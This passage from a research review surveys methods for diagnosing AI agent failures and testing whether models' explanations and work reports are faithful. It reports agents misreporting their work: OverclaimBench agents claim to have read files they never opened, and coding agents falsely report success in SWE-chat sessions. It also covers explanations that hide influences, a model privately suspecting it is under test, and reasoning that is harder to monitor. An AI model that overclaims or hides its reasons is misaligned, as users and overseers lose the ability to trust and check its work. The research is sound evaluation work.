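Chaduvula and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no features, one for each violation. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from these features and used SHAP to explain it. Intent alignment had the largest average effect (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and tool correctness (0.415). The other three features had average effects of 0.122 or less.

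This ranking averages the size of each effect and ignores its direction, so tool correctness comes third even though tool errors were associated with success. The scores also depend on how common a violation is. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, w(f − mean f), so for a given weight, the average score is largest when a violation occurs in half the runs. The judge found intent alignment violations in 25 of the 50 runs and state tracking violations in 16. If the averages cover all 50 runs, the underlying weights are almost equal, at about 0.95 and 0.97, and intent alignment comes first only because its violations are more common.

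The attribution scores explain the regression's predictions rather than the agent's behaviour. An engineer looking at one failed run could learn that a state-tracking violation lowered the predicted chance of success, but would have to read the trace to find out which booking the agent had confused. Chaduvula and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend using attribution to summarise many runs once a judge has marked the traces.

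### Failures that may not be the agent's fault

The comparison assumes that the benchmark's passes and fails are correct. Kirgis and colleagues examined the same 50 airline tasks and found problems in half of them: nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40 per cent across 13 agents.

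Some of the disputes come from the policy itself. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench and found seven where an agent could defend more than one course of action. One clause provides for compensation after "changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents took this to mean a booking had to be changed or cancelled first, so they withheld the compensation, but the answer key included it. On two tasks with this clause, three models together succeeded in one of 24 attempts.

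Answer keys can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. It failed because the answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights.

When a task is faulty, a judge that attributes the failure to something the agent did may be explaining a mistake that never happened. Bad data could make a competent agent appear to lose track of details. In one of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues rejected, for example, the reservation and the flight database gave different dates. Chaduvula and colleagues used all 50 tasks, so an unknown share of the failures they analyzed may come from faulty tasks. HAL has since published *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a set of 26 tasks without the known problems, and repeating the analysis on it would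 be an improvement.

The judge is another source of error. Chaduvula and colleagues used only GPT-5 and do not report checking its marks against those of human readers, though they acknowledge that an AI judge introduces subjectivity. When Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5 to find faulty airline tasks, it caught 23 of the 25 they had found by hand but also flagged 12 others. Detecting violations is a different task, but a similar rate of false alarms would affect the results. Random false alarms would make failed and successful runs look more alike, so the true link between state tracking and failure would be stronger than reported. If GPT-5 instead marked runs more harshly when they looked like failures, the true link would be weaker than reported.

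The results also depend on old models. OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The best agent on HAL's cleaned airline tasks succeeds 83.1 per cent of the time. Newer agents may lose track of bookings less often, so o4-mini's violation rates are a poor guide to those an airline would see now.

The general approach of reading traces for particular behaviours is more durable. Kirgis and colleagues used it on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, a difference an airline could not have learned from their similar scores for reliable success.

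### The Minimal Explanation Packet and the search for causes

Chaduvula and colleagues also propose the Minimal Explanation Packet, the standard record that Raza and colleagues recommend for each decision. Their version has three parts:

- The artifact is the explanation that a person reads, such as an account linking the agent's reasoning to its tool calls.
- The evidence includes the customer's request, what went into each tool and came out, and changes to the agent's plan or memory.
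- The verification consists of signs that the explanation is reliable, such as the judge's marks and the results of replaying the run.

For the job-posting classifier, the packet would contain the SHAP scores, the posting with its predicted label, and a stability test. For the passenger with the wrong baggage fee, the artifact might be a one-sentence explanation that the agent used the old Tuesday booking. The evidence would be the database entries for both flights, and the verification would include a state-tracking violation. It is sensible to keep the evidence next to the artifact, because the artifact may draw on the agent's own written reasoning, which is not always faithful. Chaduvula and colleagues use the packet only to organise their analysis. They do not test whether it helps anyone diagnose a failure, and they report no replays.

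Only the replays could show what caused a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step in a failed run, then re-executes everything after it. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. But agents act partly at random, so a replay may succeed by luck. If replays from a harmless step succeed 30 per cent of the time anyway, five attempts have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and the step will be wrongly counted as responsible. Shah's method is less prone to this error because it measures how a change shifts the whole distribution of outcomes.

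Without replays, it is hard to tell from a trace which step was decisive. Chaduvula and colleagues say that their method localises failures, but the marks they analyse apply to whole runs, and they do not measure how often the judge identifies the right step. Qi and colleagues measured this for their own system, TrajDebug, which tracks whether the agent later repairs each error. TrajDebug found the critical step in 52.75 per cent of the 400 customer-service failures and 24.4 per cent of 86 longer programming failures. Just asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to name the step gave the right answer in 52.5 per cent of the customer-service failures, one run fewer. Diagnoses of this quality can still help with repairs. When Qi and colleagues turned them into advice and had agents retry the failed tasks, success improved by 10.8 per cent on average.

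## Whether a model's stated reasons predict what it does

A language model's explanation of a decision may be plausible but not faithful to the model's true reasons. An airline whose agent charged the wrong baggage fee could ask the agent why, and its explanation would be much easier to read than a trace. But nobody has a full record of the true reasons to compare it with, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly.

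Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a hiring agent's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is a missing accounting certificate, that explanation should help a reader predict how the agent would treat a similar applicant who has the certificate.

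### Predicting a model's answers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions from seven public datasets. For one dataset, the model was given a description of a patient, answered whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The team also picked a second patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two features, such as age. They call the question about the second patient a counterfactual, and they used 7,000 pairs of questions across all the datasets.

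Another language model, the predictor, sees both patients and the answer about the first. It guesses the answer about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the accuracy (A) of five predictors and calculated the Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. This is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG is about 35 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative score means they made it worse.

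All 18 models had positive overall scores, from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Scores varied widely by subject, averaging 43 per cent on diabetes but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30 per cent.

Part of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that don't happen. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, the predictor Qwen3-32B wrongly expected a change 39 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20 per cent of the time with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer seem more settled, even if it named the wrong criteria. Better predictors also gained less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, an NSG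 of about 23 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for Qwen3-32B. An observer who already knows a model well may therefore learn less from its explanations than the averages suggest.

### Explanations by other models

If any sensible explanation improves predictions of a model's behavior, the improvement does not show that the model has special information about itself. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another model, which belonged to a different family but had given the same answer.

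| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better for predicting its behavior than another model's explanations, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could get this advantage by rereading its reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models do not reason this way and still had a small advantage.

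However, about nine tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation, so most of what predictors learned was something another capable model could work out from the question and the answer. The remaining advantage may not come from introspection either. A model may use the same habits of judgement to explain a case as to decide it, just as two doctors from the same school might explain each other's diagnoses well.

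### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7 per cent.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

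In the questions about income, explanations were more often highly misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Although the example above suggests a hidden preference about sex, Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and were not covering up social bias.

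Chance explains some of the failures, because no one can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. The team estimated from repeated runs that Qwen3-32B could have reached an NSG of at most 78 per cent and Gemma 3 27B at most 91 per cent. Both scored about 35 per cent, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

An employer who reads a hiring agent's explanations would therefore probably predict its decisions better on average. But if about one explanation in 13 is highly misleading, as with GPT-5.2, and the employer can't tell which ones are, the average improvement does little to help an applicant whose decision is explained misleadingly.

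### Planted cues

Earlier researchers mostly tested faithfulness by adding a cue to the prompt, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and checking whether the model's explanation mentioned it. If the cue changes the model's answer but the explanation discusses only the merits of A, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found such omissions, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found them in models trained to reason at length before answering.

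These tests work only when a model follows the cue, and newer models do so less often. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. If a model ignores the teacher's opinion, the test can't show whether it would have admitted to following it.

Other tests insert an ordinary word instead of a hint. In one example from Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about a man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It assigned a probability of 99.8 per cent to the answer that the text did not settle the question. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8 per cent to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

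Siegel and colleagues measure whether a model's explanations mention the words that influence its decisions. For each cue word, let I = 1 if it changes the decision and E = 1 if the explanation mentions it, with 0 otherwise. Their score, phi-CCT, is the correlation between I and E over all cue words. The share of influential words mentioned would be a simpler score, but a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time, which would not tell the reader which words mattered.

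Suppose researchers plant 100 cues with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Did not change it | 15 | 65 | 80 |

The simple score is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. The correlation is

(15 × 65 − 5 × 15) / √(20 × 80 × 30 × 70) = 900 / 1,833 ≈ 0.49

It is lower because the model also mentioned 15 cues that made no difference. A model that mentioned cues at random would score about zero, however many it mentioned.

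The correlation also depends on how often cues change the decision. If only 2 per cent did, and the model mentioned influential and irrelevant cues at the same rates as before, the correlation would fall to about 0.20. This matters because random insertions rarely change an answer. Siegel and colleagues propose a second measure, F-AUROC, that avoids this problem. Across 75 models, they found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure, a clearer trend than Mayne and colleagues found.

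### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

A cue test checks whether an explanation mentions one particular influence, while a prediction test checks whether the explanation helps predict decisions across a range of similar cases. Suppose a hiring agent gives experience and certificates as its reasons, and these do determine most of its decisions. Its explanations would help predict its choice between most pairs of applicants. If the agent also favours applicants whose files contain a recommendation from the manager, and never mentions this, it would fail a cue test on recommendations. The prediction test would reveal the omission only if enough pairs included one applicant with a recommendation and one without.

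Conversely, an agent might mention the recommendation whenever it affected its decision, but describe everything else so vaguely that nobody could predict what it would decide next.

Prediction tests also share a weakness with the user tests that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised, since text can help people without reflecting how the model works. Mayne and colleagues reduce this risk by having predictors guess the model's own behaviour instead of the correct answer, but some risk remains because explanations written by other models also help predictors. A targeted test is better for detecting a specific hidden influence, such as an applicant's name, while NSG is better for deciding whether a model's explanations are worth reading.

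### Objections to testing self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Most of these tests involve changing the input and observing what happens to the output. They set simulatability aside in a footnote, but parts of their argument also apply to it.

A model's answers vary between runs, so a decision that changes after someone plants a cue may have changed by chance. Repeated runs can account for this variation, but they require more computation.

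Trivial changes such as a missing comma also affect models' answers. Perhaps almost any extra word would have made Qwen2.5-72B decide that the man was outdoors, in which case "greyish" was hardly its reason. This is a serious problem for tests that insert single words. Using real patients' records avoids unnatural sentences, but an answer could still depend on a record's wording rather than its content.

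Finally, a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still call a film review positive after someone deletes every word that expresses an opinion. This objection is weaker. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that if an explanation cites those words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation was probably unfaithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether people can act on them, and treat them as arguments for a person to weigh. A manager can use an explanation this way, because the manager can check whether an applicant has a certificate regardless of what drove the agent's decision. But the applicant may spend a year earning the certificate, and needs to know that lacking it was the real reason for the decision. The researchers accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation,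 so their proposal still requires some way of testing faithfulness.

### Training models to disclose influences

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to improve faithfulness in two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the model's decision, or left out an inserted word that had not changed it.

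With random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Cheah and colleagues report higher correlations, 0.66 and 0.61, for hints about what a user or teacher believes. But they give the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be an error. They also balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the decision, which tends to raise the correlation. In the example with 100 cues, it would rise from 0.49 to 0.56.

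The other method trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55 for random words, but their explanations still didn't mention the influence.

The models' learning was also fairly specific to the type of influence used in training. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training only on random words, but training on hints did not carry over to random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A developer who trained a hiring agent to admit the influence of a manager's recommendation could not assume that it would also admit the influence of a foreign-sounding name.

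The team also recorded only once, before training, which insertions changed the decision. The scores could therefore have improved partly because the models' decisions moved closer to those records, and not because the explanations became more honest. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring influence again at each step.

### Whether written reasoning determines the answer

Agents usually write a chain of thought before they act. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in this reasoning to test whether it is how the model actually decides. They took a correct chain of thought, corrupted one step (changing a 2 to a 7, for instance), deleted everything after it and made the model continue.

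On school mathematics, the small model Gemma-2-9B nearly always recovered from the error, which led to a wrong answer in only 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in multistep arithmetic problems from the harder set, 64.5 per cent of the answers were wrong.

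Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning can be decorative on easy tasks, because the model reaches the answer without it. But if someone corrupts a number in the reasoning and the model uses the right one anyway without mentioning the error, the model may just be robust. Its original reasoning could still have produced its original answer. The results for hard tasks are more informative because the text clearly affects what the model does next, though the text may still omit other influences.

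### From reasoning to action in poker

After an agent reaches a conclusion, it still has to carry it out. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied both steps in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker, with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

In poker, a researcher can check reasoning with arithmetic. A hand's equity is roughly its chance of winning, and the pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that payment. If a player must pay 10 chips to stay in and the pot is 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.17. Wang had agents write down both numbers and a rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the bet). The agents then stated a decision and acted.

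The agents almost always did what they had just decided. The action differed from the stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Haiku, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek and 1.8 per cent for Gemini.

These figures depend on how the researcher identifies the decision. Wang also tried a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. By this method, Haiku contradicted itself 26 per cent of the time and Gemini 22 per cent. The program was often wrong, because an agent may mention several options before settling on one. It is therefore better to have agents state the decision in a fixed format when checking their reasoning against their actions. The agents in this study stated the decision immediately before acting, which makes agreement easy, so the low figures do not show that an agent will keep to a plan it wrote 50 steps earlier.

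The agents were less consistent in turning the numbers into decisions. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 against pot odds of 0.167. The rule clearly required a raise, but Haiku called on the grounds that its hand was only marginally strong against several opponents. Wang could classify 653 of Haiku's errors. About 38 per cent came from a poor estimate of equity and 29 per cent were close decisions. In the other 33 per cent, Haiku misapplied the rule, almost always by playing too cautiously. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 8 per cent of its errors.

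Some of this caution may come from the comparison itself, because when the rule requires a raise, every possible mistake is more cautious than the correct action. Wang's instructions also supplied the rule, which is crude. Haiku may have called for the reason it gave about its opponents, in which case its explanation was faithful even though the call broke the rule. When told to apply the rule mechanically, Haiku misapplied it in 6.8 per cent of decisions, down from 13.9 per cent. A manager who reads a hiring agent's scoring rule should still check that the scores follow from it.

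### The belief-action gap

The poker study compares one piece of an agent's text with another. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares an agent's actions with information inside the model. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid.

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Okcu and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from these activations. They treated the probes' output, a probability for each possible situation, as the agent's belief. They also inferred from the agent's choices how much value it placed on each situation. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action under that belief, minus the expected value of the action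 the agent took.

Suppose the probes give an 80 per cent chance that the agent is in square A and 20 per cent that it is in square B. Moving up is worth 3 from A and 1 from B, so its expected value is 2.6. Moving right is worth 1 from A and 2 from B, which gives 1.2. If the agent moves right, the gap is 1.4.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers forced the agent to act immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. Reasoning made actions more consistent with the decoded beliefs, although those beliefs became less certain. When the researchers asked the model separately about three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

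These measurements are rough. After the model had reasoned, the probes named the exact square in only 13 per cent of situations they had not been trained on, and the inferred values predicted 45 per cent of actions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Some of the gap may therefore be measurement error, and Okcu and colleagues say that the gap does not by itself identify the cause of a failure.

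The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the agent choose an action each time. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent announced a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) before the announcement. Someone who treats the announcement as the moment of decision would therefore usually place the decision too late. The reasoning text still affected the agent's choice. When the researchers inserted reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's action followed the inserted text.

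### Reading reasons from internal activity

If a model doesn't write out some of its reasons, researchers could look for them in its activations. This is becoming more urgent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Anthropic published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

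One approach translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must have carried.

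Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not write this down, and independent methods supported the finding. A model may behave differently when it expects an evaluation, and its explanation of its own behavior can omit that influence.

The descriptions may be unfaithful, just like the explanations they are meant to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward accurate reconstruction and do not directly train the descriptions to be faithful or easy to understand, so a description could contain enough truth for a good reconstruction and still include plausible but false details. Their tests show that descriptions become more informative during training, but an investigator would still need other evidence before relying on any one of them.

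A simpler tool, the J++ lens, picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

Information that researchers can read from a model does not necessarily drive its behaviour. Okcu and colleagues could read with high accuracy whether the grid agent held the key, but editing the activations gave them only limited control over its actions. Jia and Mu could predict from activations whether a model would follow a planted error, but their strongest edits changed the outcome in only about a quarter of the cases where the model followed the error.

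Lindsey reports that fully explaining how these models work has proved hard, while translation into text is progressing well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

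## Whether agents report their own work truthfully

When an agent finishes a long task, the user may read only its report of the work. False reports are easier to expose than unfaithful explanations, because researchers can check a report against a log of what the agent did, but the log does not fully show why the agent did it. Checking reports therefore does not require indirect tests such as planted cues.

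### How OverclaimBench works

OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), compares agents' reports with their logs. In each of its five tasks, an agent has to write a one-page brief on a collection of files. The tasks are to check the security of a billing service (100 files), check the security of a cloud configuration (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs (240), and plan a software team's next few weeks of work (519).

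Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own software, such as Claude Code, and could have held all the files for any task in memory at once. The instructions did not pressure the agent to cheat, and they told it to state the scope of its review.

A program uses the log to work out which files the agent touched. A file counts as touched if a tool returned at least one line of it that appears in no other file. A search that returns one such line from a 300-line file is enough, even if the agent saw nothing else in the file. Seeing only the file's name does not count.

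When a run left any file untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and chose a label:

- Admission: the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything.
- Omission: the agent did not disclose the gap, but did not explicitly claim to have read everything either.
- Overclaim: the agent claimed to have read files in full, although it had not touched at least one of them.

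Smyth and colleagues call omissions and overclaims misleading. They had the judge label every incomplete run eight times, and all eight labels agreed for 91.1 per cent of the runs. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct.

### What the agents reported

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent). The reports from 622 of those 774 runs were misleading (80.4 per cent).

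| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
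| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra misled more subtly, by truthfully writing that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. Compiling a file does not show the agent what is in it, and the agent did not mention that it had never opened 85 of the modules.

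Agents sometimes reported their work honestly. In another run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap in its account was a group of 113 unread proofs.

The differences between models may partly reflect the software they ran in, since each company's product gives its model different instructions and tools.

### Whether agents may skip files

An experienced engineer writing a one-page security brief would probably search for risky code and ignore the rest. Leaving a list of currency codes unopened may be good judgement, so it seems unfair to penalise an agent for reading selectively.

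The scoring largely allows for this. A file counts as touched if a search returns even one line from it, and an agent never loses credit for skipping the rest. An agent that leaves files untouched can avoid being labeled misleading by adding a sentence about what it skipped, and the instructions already asked it to state its scope.

This answers the objection for overclaims, because an agent that opened one proof did not read 240, whatever its reading strategy. It is less convincing for omissions. A user who wants a short brief may not assume that the agent opened every file, and the judge has some room to interpret a phrase such as "cross-checked the 240 lemma files". Even excluding omissions, agents made an explicit false claim in 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8 per cent).

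The lenient rule also accepts some doubtful reports. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57 per cent of their lines, and wrote that it had read them all. OverclaimBench counts that run as complete. In 17.8 per cent of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

The 80.4 per cent figure is not a rate for everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

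### Delegating to subagents

Some agents can split a task among subagents, which are further copies of a model that report back when done. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them from doing so in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
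| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because a larger share of incomplete reviews misled the user with subagents than without. The increase came from the Claude models, as the share for the GPT models was already close to 100 per cent. However, the last row, calculated from their counts, shows that a user was less likely to receive a misleading report when the agent used subagents, because more reviews were complete.

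Admissions fell from 66 to 12, perhaps because the main agent often did not know what its subagents had skipped. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

### Missed defects

A false claim of completeness would matter less if the agent had still found everything important. To test whether agents had, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off.

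Agents that overclaimed missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2 per cent). Agents that left the gap out of their reports missed 42.0 per cent, and agents that touched every file missed 342 of 1,055 (32.4 per cent).

Overclaiming did not itself cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 per cent of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8 per cent), partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot. The mix of tasks may affect the 1.8-fold figure too. But a user who reads an admission knows the unread files may contain problems, whereas an overclaim gives them a reason to stop looking.

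### False claims in developers' sessions

Researchers can study evidence from ordinary work in SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports in these sessions and counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradicted or did not support it.

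In one session, a developer asked an agent to fix a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that they would now exist before the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked again and found that its new code did nothing. The code discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

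To classify such claims, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the fault. They sorted 339 claims into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project |
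| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one component for missing sound, although its checks had not isolated that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It placed a fix in a set of changes that the team had merged an hour before the fix existed |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and the tests it mentioned had passed, so a user who checked only that the tests passed could still accept a false report.

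Yang and colleagues separately examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, because challenged claims cannot show how common unfaithful claims are. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24 per cent), and 100 of these reports had more than one. The true share in the sample could be higher, because the records were too incomplete to settle some claims. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for the whole dataset.

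### Why the rates differ

The 80.4 per cent is a share of the runs in which an agent had already skipped a file, while the 37.24 per cent is a share of all sampled reports, so they are not evidence that agents mislead users about twice as often in tests as in real work. Across all its runs, OverclaimBench found misleading reports in 54.6 per cent and explicit overclaims in 35.9 per cent.

The last figure is close to 37.24 per cent, but probably by coincidence. OverclaimBench covers only claims about which files an agent read, in five demanding tasks. Yang and colleagues examined every kind of claim about the work, in tasks of all sizes, and counted a report among the 162 even if its only error was a miscounted to-do list.

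A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang of the research organisation Transluce used a language model to look for agents that oversold their success. Zhang found severe cases in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to users. False claims therefore seem common in this dataset, but most are probably not severe.

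A report with no false claims can still leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that reports in SWE-chat referred to only 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions on average. This is partly unavoidable, as a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, the further a run strayed from the agent's stated plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the logged actions (a rank correlation of 0.55). Reports may therefore be least informative about the process when the agent has departed from its plan.

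### What happens when a user objects

Yang and colleagues also found that after a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long disputes raised the averages. The minutes include only the time the agent spent writing or running tools, not the time the user spent reading and typing.

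When an agent gave a false report of its work, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of their messages, compared with 17.90 per cent in other sessions. Excluding the user's first challenge to the report in each case, the figure was still 30.71 per cent. The false reports may not be the only reason for the dissatisfaction, because these users often had software that still did not work. Much of the extra time in these cases also went on finishing or repairing the work, which someone would have had to do even after an honest report.

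These figures cover only cases where the user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it. Disputes where the agent kept insisting it was right might take longer. A false claim that nobody notices adds no turns, but someone may later build on work that does not exist.

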